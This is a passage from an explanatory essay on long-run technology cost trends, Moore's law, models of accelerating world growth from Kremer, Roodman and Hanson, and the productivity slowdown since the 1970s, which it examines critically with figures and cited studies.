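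### How much the rates differ

The technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved at very different speeds. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages per year.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 1.5 years |
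| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars, US | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Milk, US | 79 | 2% | 35 years |
| Aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years |

DNA sequencing, laser diodes and the three kinds of computer hardware in the table were the only technologies whose costs fell by more than about 12% a year. The median for all 53 technologies was about 7% a year. Computing is therefore a poor guide to how fast other technologies improve, even though their costs follow the same kind of curve.

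The sample probably overstates how fast technology in general improves. The researchers collected whatever cost records they could find, and people may be more likely to keep such records for products that are improving. The 53 technologies also exclude the 13 that showed no significant improvement, among them crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity.

Some costs in the data are also hard to compare over time. A television from the end of the record is much better than one from the beginning, so the change in price understates how much televisions improved. Farmer and Lafond could not correct every record for quality, and dropping all the doubtful ones would have left them little data.

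Solar power shows that a technology can keep improving quickly even as its rate of improvement falls. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond put the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year, which implies that the cost fell by about a sixth every year between 1956 and 1980. Because the fall after 1980 was erratic, they gave a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

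More recent research also looks at how widely people use a technology. Lafond's chapter *Forecasting technological progress* (2025), written for a Santa Fe Institute Press volume, brings together a decade of Oxford work on forecasting the costs and spread of new technologies. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use S-curves to forecast that spread. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, which is similar to all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range is 18 to 290 trillion.

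If Wright's law is right and the use of solar panels follows an S-curve, the yearly fall in their cost will slow as the market fills up and production stops growing exponentially. Costs could still fall by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Has progress in computing sped up?

Computing provides the best evidence that a technology's rate of improvement can rise. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) used price and performance data to compare 253 devices with a person calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. Computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as powerful as this person, depending on how he measured performance.

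Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, and most of that improvement came after it. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was only six times as fast as one without. Even if machines had become a hundred times as fast as a clerk by 1940, that would be fewer than 7 doublings. The total improvement was between 41 and 46 doublings, so at least 34 would have come in the following 65 years or so, about one every two years.

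The exact improvement is uncertain because computers now do different work. Nordhaus measured early machines mainly by how fast they could add and recent ones by how fast they ran complex programs, then linked the results into one series. But no plausible error in linking the measures could explain a trillionfold improvement.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier tested for rising rates more formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using data on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and the cost of each. Five of the six records went back to the 19th century. In all six, doubling times had shortened, and the researchers could reject a constant exponential rate.

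They could not tell whether the rates had risen continuously or all at once. They compared three alternatives to a constant rate:

- **A hyperbola**, for which the data were too uncertain to give a meaningful estimate of the date when performance would become infinite.
- **Two exponentials joined together**, in which the rate changes once and is otherwise constant. On a score that penalises complicated formulas, this did better than the hyperbola for five of the six records.
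- **Kurzweil's double exponential**, which scored worse than the hyperbola for four of the six.

The differences in score were too small to show which model was better, but the choice of model greatly affects forecasts. If the rate changed once, perhaps when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, there is no reason to expect it to keep rising. Nagy and colleagues reasonably objected that if a trend can change once, it can change again, so the joined exponentials are probably a poor guide to the future.

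Their method could miss a recent slowdown because it used only record-breaking performances, and a technology that has stalled adds no new records. The data came from a paper published in 2006, too early to show most of what has happened to chips since.

*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports faster-than-exponential improvement outside computing, in small arms from bows to modern firearms over about 800 years. But the study used the same historical data to choose its measure of performance and to find the trend. A simpler measure, the kinetic energy of the projectile, showed no exponential or faster-than-exponential trend, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

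### What has happened to chips

For decades, transistor counts followed Moore's law closely. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4, in 2000. That is a doubling about every two years.

Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Chipmakers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When the relationship broke down, clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) stopped rising exponentially. Transistor counts kept growing, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

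Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* included an exponential projection of clock speed up to 2016, taken from a 2002 industry forecast. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) note that actual speeds fell far short of the projection. They also found that computations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil usually emphasises, were still growing exponentially.

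Some kinds of memory improved more slowly over time. The capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main working memory, doubled every 18 months for two decades. After 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The price of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for the next few years.

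Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They found that the performance of ordinary processors had improved about a hundredfold since 2000, but that the date of the slowdown depended on the measure. The time a processor needed for a single task began to fall more slowly around 2005. The number of tasks it could complete in a given time, which benefits from extra cores, kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015.

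Coyle and Hampton concluded that the cost of computation, including graphics chips and cloud computing, was still falling rapidly, though more slowly than before the mid-2010s. The timing is approximate because their model for ordinary processors allowed the rate to change only in 2005 and 2015. Their performance data came mainly from high-end servers, which may not be typical of all computers. They thought wider use of the cloud and new AI models might speed up progress again. Their figures end before the boom in AI chips that began in 2023.

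The move from faster processors to more processors is a good example of Kurzweil's series of S-curves. But the new method did not arrive early enough or work well enough to raise the overall rate of improvement. Keeping the trend going also became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of building a chip factory was doubling every three years.

### Technologies that levelled off or never improved much

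Passenger aircraft became much faster in the middle of the 20th century and then stopped getting faster. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707, introduced in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 km/h. The Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, cruises at about the same speed. If airliner speeds had kept rising at the annual percentage rate of 1936–1958, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 km/h. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

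Coal has hardly become cheaper. Its price, after inflation, fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond found in 2015 that it was about the same as in 1890. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for much of the 20th century, then began to rise around 1980. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, which limited how much even a much cheaper power station could reduce the total.

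The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts predicted costs about a third of the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond also report that the prices of more than a hundred minerals each changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

Many technologies improve exponentially for decades, so these cases do not show that every exponential trend is about to end. The rates are mostly steady but range from about 1% to more than 50% a year, so other technologies may improve much more slowly than computing. Improvement in information technology sped up during the 20th century but has since slowed in some areas, and there is little sign that rates are rising across technologies in general.

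Even if every rate stayed fixed, technology as a whole could seem to speed up or slow down, depending on how someone combined the rates. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of either of two products, and the price of the first falls by 2% a year while the price of the second falls by 40%. The average number of units a dollar buys rises by 34% in the first year and by 66% in the eleventh, because the second product comes to dominate the average. But the cost of buying one unit of each falls by 21% in the first year and by only about 2% in the eleventh, because by then the first product accounts for almost all of that cost.

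## Has economic growth accelerated over the long run of history?

Technologies improve at different rates, and one way to combine them is to add up everything people produce, valued at market prices. Economists call this total "output". Estimates of world output in the distant past are rough, but they go back much further than any record of a single technology's cost.

These estimates leave little doubt that growth is faster now than in prehistory. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Economists disagree about whether the growth rate rose gradually as the economy got bigger or jumped a few times, with long steady periods in between.

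### What the early estimates rest on

Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that whenever people learned to grow more food, the population would rise until it had used up the gain. If so, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, and economists can treat population as a rough record of technology. Living standards have risen greatly in the last two centuries, so output is now the better measure. Both can also rise without new inventions, because farmers can clear new land and a poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines invented elsewhere decades earlier.

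*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) shows how economists build a series this long. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 a year, a common figure for subsistence, to get world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated income per head for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. Almost all the early growth in his series therefore comes from population estimates.

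Most of those estimates come from an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They had some ancient censuses from China and Rome, but little evidence for most of the world. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes their defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that many of the figures are little more than guesses and that statistical results based on them are unreliable. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred the size of a population from their view of its economy, so estimates of economic growth based on their figures partly reflect what McEvedy and Jones already believed about that growth.

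A database that climate researchers use puts the possible error in estimates of world population at 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1, 25% for 1700 and 5% for 1900. Estimates of early income are no more certain. DeLong (1998) estimated incomes going back a million years. He inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he had found in data from the early 19th century to the Second World War. His method implies that income per head rose by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly.

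### How a bigger population could speed up growth

In the main theory of gradual acceleration, more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Kremer (1993) presents a short model of this feedback loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

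The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per head, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.

Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population always adjusts until output per head is back at subsistence. Better technology then allows a larger population, and the two growth rates are proportional:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

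If α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology.

The last step concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g·p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the steps together gives:

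growth rate of p = c·p, where c = g/(1 − α)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, so growth is hyperbolic, which is the case φ = 2 in the equation from the first section. Suppose the population is 200 million in 1026 and growing by 0.1% a year.

| Year | Population in the model | Growth per year | Years to next doubling | Kremer's nearest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1026 | 200 million | 0.1% | 500 | 265 million (1000) |
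| 1526 | 400 million | 0.2% | 250 | 425 million (1500) |
| 1776 | 800 million | 0.4% | 125 | 900 million (1800) |
| 1901 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 62 | 1.6 billion (1900) |
| 1963 | 3.2 billion | 1.6% | 31 | 3.0 billion (1960) |
| 1995 | 6.4 billion | 3.2% | 16 | 5.3 billion (1990) |

The striking match isn't a test of the model, because these starting values are based on curves that researchers had already fitted to the real figures. The modeled population reaches 20 billion in 2016 and becomes infinite in 2026.

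Growth can be faster than exponential even if existing knowledge doesn't help inventors. Kremer considers a more general version in which technology grows at the speed A′ = g·p·A^φ. That case is φ = 0, where a fixed population would make only linear progress. But if population rises with output and α is two-thirds, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(2/3), because each improvement supports more inventors.

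The feedback produces acceleration unless ideas get harder to find very quickly. When land accounts for a third of production, as in that example, φ would have to be −2 or lower to prevent acceleration. In a version with capital, where land accounts for a tenth, φ would have to be −9 or lower. Roodman cites an estimate of about −2.1 from American data since 1930. At that value, the model predicts acceleration when land's share is a tenth but not quite when it is a third, and both shares are plausible.

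### Von Foerster's doomsday and Kremer's test

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that people, unlike other animals, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at overcoming its difficulties. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect this to happen and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

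IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that the curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population fell behind it only from about 1993. But the growth rate of world population had already peaked at 2.1% in 1968. The actual rate that year was higher than the curve's, so population stayed close to the curve for 25 years after the growth rate stopped rising. In 2026, the year in which the curve becomes infinite, world population is a little over 8 billion.

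Kremer extended the data to a million years BC and checked whether population grew faster when it was larger. By his figures, the population was 4 million and growing by 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BC, and 3 billion and growing by 2% a year in 1960. Between those dates, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Kremer concluded that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for most of history, until growth levelled off in recent decades.

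That pattern alone can't show that larger populations cause faster growth, because anything that made growth speed up would also leave later populations both larger and faster-growing. Kremer therefore compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, and cut off Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, because they could support more people from the start.

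When European ships renewed contact, the regions ranked as predicted, with larger ones more advanced. Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times, so the result deserves some weight. But larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and Eurasia had a great many, so size could have helped even if the number of inventors had no effect.

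A common objection to the theory is that China and India had huge populations but did not lead the Industrial Revolution. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so a country's technology depends on everyone whose inventions can reach it. He adds that inventors may be less productive in poor countries. This answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test after 1500, when almost the whole world was in contact.

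### Adding chance to the model

Real growth is not as smooth as these curves, because plagues, wars and lucky inventions can affect it for centuries. Roodman built a model that includes such shocks. A simplified version is:

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ accounts for steady losses, such as equipment wearing out. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above 0, as in Kremer's simplest model, where B = 1, growth can be faster than exponential and reach infinity at a finite date.

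Roodman's preferred fit used output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raised the first term of the growth rate by about 46%. In the model, starting from 2019 output, half of the possible futures reached infinite output by 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

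Roodman interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse. He does not believe output will become infinite. In one of his simulations without random shocks, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then falls to zero.

The date changed little when Roodman raised all the early figures and then lowered them all, by large amounts for the oldest ones. He got 2043 and 2050. But this test doesn't cover the more worrying possibility that one estimate is much too high and the next much too low, which would change the shape of the curve.

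The model predicted recent growth poorly. Roodman fitted it using only the data before each date, then compared its predictions with the actual outcome. World output was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but unusually low compared with the simulations at all four dates since 1990. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, world output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged about 3.7% a year since 2000.

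The date at which Roodman's model projects infinite economic output has also moved. With data only up to 2000, the projected date was 2031, or 31 years later. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years later.

The model also fits output per head badly. When Roodman fitted it to the world average, and then to France as a stand-in for the richest economies, output per head in the typical simulated history became infinite before 6000 BC. This weakness is important because output per head is a better guide to modern technology than total output, which also rises with population.

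### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth consists of long exponential eras with fast transitions between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three such eras to estimates of world output over two million years. In the round figures usually quoted from his work, output doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

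An economy can enter a new era of faster growth even if each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows by about 0.08% a year. The rate rises to 0.2% after 75 years, 2.2% after 150 years, and 4.5% after 225 years, close to the industrial sector's own rate of 4.6%. Someone who looked only at total output would see more than two centuries of acceleration, which could easily look like part of a hyperbola.

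Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, also suggested that the economy might enter a faster era within about 50 years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. On the round figures, the first transition made growth about 280 times faster and the second about 60 times faster. A third transition in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. But two transitions are far too few to show how often such changes happen, or whether there will be a third. The data are weak here too, since Hanson (2000) relied mainly on DeLong's series.

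### Can the data distinguish a smooth curve from a few jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

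Whether early population growth appears to have accelerated can depend on one uncertain number, the population in AD 1. In Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, and then to 610 million by 1700. The first increase is about 42-fold over 10,000 years. At the later growth rate, population would have grown about 1,800-fold over the same length of time, so growth seems to have sped up a lot. But if the population in AD 1 was about 300 million, which is 75% higher and within the climate database's margin of error, the growth rates before and after AD 1 are almost the same.

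Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Kremer's to population before 1700, and discusses the result in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. His range for the exponent, which corresponds to B, was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1, and most of Garfinkel's range is above 0. Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor for the result to mean much.

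Archaeology provides some independent evidence, because researchers can estimate changes in population from the number of remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that the population of early farmers in Europe grew at the same rate as that of people in North America who were still foraging. This counts against the view that farming immediately began an era of faster growth. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on Garfinkel's essay, doubts that the method can track growth when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

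Christiano defends gradual acceleration on other grounds. He argues that a model with several separate eras has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the past better even if the eras aren't real. He also argues that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better, and that three pure exponentials fit this period badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like gradual acceleration, and that it may have had unusual causes. Potatoes and maize from the Americas helped populations grow. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had cheap coal, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing there.

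Garfinkel has the stronger case about the period before 1500, because the figures are too uncertain to support any particular curve. But poor data aren't evidence against gradual acceleration. Christiano is right that many separate causes don't explain a sudden jump unless something made them change together.

### Why extra output no longer brings extra people

The feedback between people and ideas requires higher output to lead to a larger population, and it no longer reliably does. As countries developed, death rates fell, and then families began to have fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from almost 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in 2015–2020, even though people had become much richer. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on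 each. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

Kremer's general equation shows what this does to growth. Dividing A′ = g·p·A^φ by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = g·p/A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, whatever happens to output. The growth rate of technology is then constant only when p and A^(1−φ) grow equally fast, so it settles at n/(1 − φ). With population growth of 1% and φ = 0.5, technology improves by 2% a year. If population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The same equation for ideas can therefore give faster-than-exponential growth before the demographic transition and exponential or slower growth after it, unless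 something else, such as AI, makes up for the slower population growth.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this argument to reconcile two facts that seem to conflict. Growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but output per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. In the United States, it has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

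The explanation is incomplete. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in output per head did not slow to match. Americans also use ideas from abroad, and the share of people in research can rise for a while, so growth does not depend on the American population alone. But Roodman is right that economists can explain the long acceleration more easily than the steady growth that followed it.

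Growth may even have been slower than exponential. Economists often measure technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital do not account for. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. A gain of one point a year is 2% growth when TFP is 50 but 1% when it is 100. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like a few jumps than a smooth curve. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report similar results across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better than the exponential one.

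### Is acceleration the historical norm?

The answer depends partly on whether we count years or doublings. World output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, and more than 6 of those doublings came after 1820, so we see a lot of acceleration if we give every doubling equal weight. But the years since 1820 make up less than 2% of the period, and almost nobody who lived before then could have noticed growth speeding up.

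If Kremer and Roodman are right about the distant past, growth has tended to accelerate over the long run, and the past 60 years or so are an exception. But in their models, growth accelerates because output feeds back into population and the other inputs to production. Extra output no longer brings extra people, so the long history of acceleration is a weak reason to expect more acceleration.

If Hanson is right, steady exponential growth is normal and acceleration is rare. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that we should then expect slower growth than a smooth hyperbola implies while the current era lasts, but that a much faster era could follow. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that no more will come. He also notes that a series of ever faster eras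 could lead to something like a singularity, as a hyperbola does.

If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, as Garfinkel thinks it may have been, there is no general pattern of acceleration to extrapolate. Growth could still speed up again, but anyone predicting this would need a reason other than the historical growth trend.

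## Has progress slowed since the 1970s, and are new ideas getting harder to find?

Many economists think technological progress has slowed since the 1970s. Estimates of world output over thousands of years are too coarse to show whether it has, but economists have much better figures for recent decades, at least for rich countries. Their usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In official US figures, it grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and at about half that rate over the next two decades.

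Companies and governments spend far more on research than they did in the 1970s, but productivity is not growing any faster. This is another reason to doubt that technology is accelerating, and some economists conclude from it that new ideas are getting harder to find.

### The case for stagnation

Two economists did much to bring the slowdown to public attention. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen argued that America had already picked the "low-hanging fruit" of modern history, though he predicted in the subtitle that the country would eventually recover. Robert Gordon was more pessimistic, arguing in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that no present or future invention would match the benefits of those of the industrial era.

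Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, quote Gordon's figures showing that the US economy grew by 3.2% a year between 1970 and 2006, but by only 1.4% a year between 2006 and 2016. This comparison probably exaggerates any slowdown in technological progress, because total output also depends on how many people are working, and the second period includes the deep recession of 2008–2009.

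Labour productivity is a better guide because it measures output per hour. The table uses figures for the US business sector from *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco report. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of labour productivity growth that does not come from extra capital, better skills or more intensive use of workers and equipment.

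| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Part due to TFP | Part due to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

Output per hour would double in about 21 years at the 1996–2004 growth rate and in about 47 years at the 2005–2022 rate. Growth revived when firms adopted computers and the internet, so it has not declined steadily since 1973, although Gordon considers that revival a temporary exception.

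One explanation for such waves is that growth depends on a few general purpose technologies, breakthroughs that many later inventions build on. Electricity made possible the radio, the washing machine and much else. Once almost every American home had electricity, further improvements in heating and lighting mattered less. But Cowen and Southwood note that watchmaking and shipbuilding, which had little to do with fossil fuels, also improved during the Industrial Revolution, so widespread tinkering may have mattered more than any single breakthrough.

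### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Statisticians struggle to value free products and improvements in quality. When a phone replaces a camera, a map and a radio, people may be much better off even though they spend less. But these measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they have grown, because an error of the same size every year would lower measured growth equally before and after the slowdown began.

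The extra errors would also have to be very large. If output per hour had really kept growing by 3.3% a year from 2005 to 2022, it would have ended about 37% above the official figure.

Some errors make growth look too fast. Official output leaves out unpaid work at home, so it rises when people take paid jobs and buy meals and childcare instead. Cowen and Southwood report that household services were worth about 37% of US output in 1965 and 23% in 2017. Including them would lower average annual growth over those 52 years by about 0.2 percentage points. This makes the slowdown since the mid-20th century look slightly worse, but it has little bearing on the slowdown after 2004, because American women had mostly moved into paid work by 2000.

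A more promising argument concerns investments that the accounts leave out. A firm might have 100 people making 100 units a day. If it moves five of them to developing a new way of working, measured output falls to 95, because statisticians don't count the development work as output. The firm still has 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. When the new system is ready and all 100 return to production, they make 110 units. Measured productivity then jumps by 16% from its lower level, though the real improvement is 10%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

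In the spring 2026 issue of the International Productivity Monitor, an economics journal, Ahmed Bounfour and colleagues estimate that this effect may hide up to 1.6 percentage points of US TFP growth a year. That is about as large as the fall in TFP growth after 2004. But it is an upper estimate, and firms were also investing heavily in software during the 1990s boom, so correcting the figures would probably raise growth in that period too. They found much smaller effects in Europe and Japan, so the J-curve is a poor explanation for slow growth there.

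Health care makes up 17% of the US economy, and official figures largely miss improvements in treatment. In the same issue, Calvin Ackley and colleagues measured the sector's output by gains in health and found substantial productivity growth. If official figures understated growth in health care by two percentage points a year, correcting them would raise growth in the whole economy by about 0.3 points, which is much too little to remove the slowdown.

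The decline in US manufacturing productivity is evidence against attributing the slowdown mainly to poorly measured services, because factory output is usually easier to measure. Manufacturing productivity grew by 3.3% a year from 1987 to 2010, then fell by 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2023. Gordon and Kenneth Ryu attribute this partly to competition from imports, which reduced domestic investment and innovation, and partly to diminishing returns to innovation.

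### Can productivity slow down while technology keeps improving?

Average productivity growth can fall even if every industry improves as fast as before. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If people divide their spending equally between the two, average growth is about 2%. If three-quarters of their spending goes to services, it is about 1.5%. People tend to spend a larger share of their income on services as they become richer, so part of the slowdown may be a result of earlier growth.

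*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the fall in US TFP growth since 2000 to this shift. Vollrath also found that Americans were moving around the country less, which makes it harder for growing firms to find workers. Neither change means that inventors are achieving less.

*The Great Stagnation*, an essay on the science blog Nintil, accepts that TFP growth has slowed but argues that there was no general slowdown in technology in 1970 or at any other time. Batteries and solar panels have kept improving, and researchers have developed new methods, such as sequencing the genetic material of single cells. This fits the cost records discussed earlier, in which most technologies improved at fairly steady rates.

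Those trends can't settle the matter, because they show only how fast existing technologies improve. Nintil acknowledges that each technology could keep its pace while fundamentally new ones became rarer. A technology's effect on the economy also depends on how much people spend on it. If a product takes 1% of all spending, a 40% fall in its price over a year lets people buy the same things for 0.4% less. A 2% fall saves them as much if the product takes 20% of spending. Chips can therefore improve very rapidly while the economy as a whole grows slowly.

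The answer also depends on whether we look at the richest countries or the whole world. Cowen and Southwood find that most measures of progress per person have slowed in rich countries, while measures of total progress have done well. World output, for example, rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion. But much of this growth came from poorer countries adopting existing technologies.

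Technologies seem to spread faster than they used to. Countries took an average of 130 years to adopt the spinning machinery of 1779 and 46 years to adopt the telegraph, which dates from 1835. The averages for the mobile phone and the internet were 14 years and 6 years. This faster adoption doesn't show that people are inventing things faster.

### The pick-up since 2023

US output per hour has grown by 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, one percentage point faster than in 2005–2022. Total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that acceleration. According to Li, investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment together added 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution.

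A standard equation shows how labour productivity and TFP can diverge:

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + a × growth in capital per hour + changes in skills and utilisation

Here a is capital's share of income, often about one-third, and utilisation is how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. If firms increase the equipment per hour of work by 3% a year, output per hour rises by about 1% a year even if nobody invents anything. Firms building data centres can raise labour productivity this way before AI makes the rest of the economy more efficient.

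This kind of growth is hard to sustain through investment alone, because each addition of the same equipment usually helps less than the one before. But it could also be the start of a period of high growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares recent figures with those of the 1990s. Labour productivity began to grow faster than TFP around mid-1996, and TFP growth turned out to be high for the period as a whole.

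In one statistical model, the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. The model gives a 57% chance that the US was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 when it uses labour productivity, and a 21% chance when it uses total factor productivity (TFP).

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that people usually recognise a surge only after it has lasted for years. If growth in a typical year is 1.5 percentage points above or below its long-run average, an average over three and a half years will typically be off by about 0.8 points. The recent increase is only slightly larger than that. Statisticians also revise their early figures. When the San Francisco Fed researchers gave their model data only up to 1997, it did not clearly identify the boom already under way, even though they used revised figures that nobody had at the time.

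AI's contribution to productivity growth so far is also unclear. US firms use AI most in professional services, information, finance and education. Li finds that professional services have contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but the contributions of the other three have not grown faster. An industry can adopt AI long before it reorganises its work well enough to benefit, so these figures are weak evidence about AI's eventual effect.

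### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with the effort that went into it. They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They calculated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a company spends $80 million on research and such a worker earns $80,000, it has 1,000 "effective" researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers.

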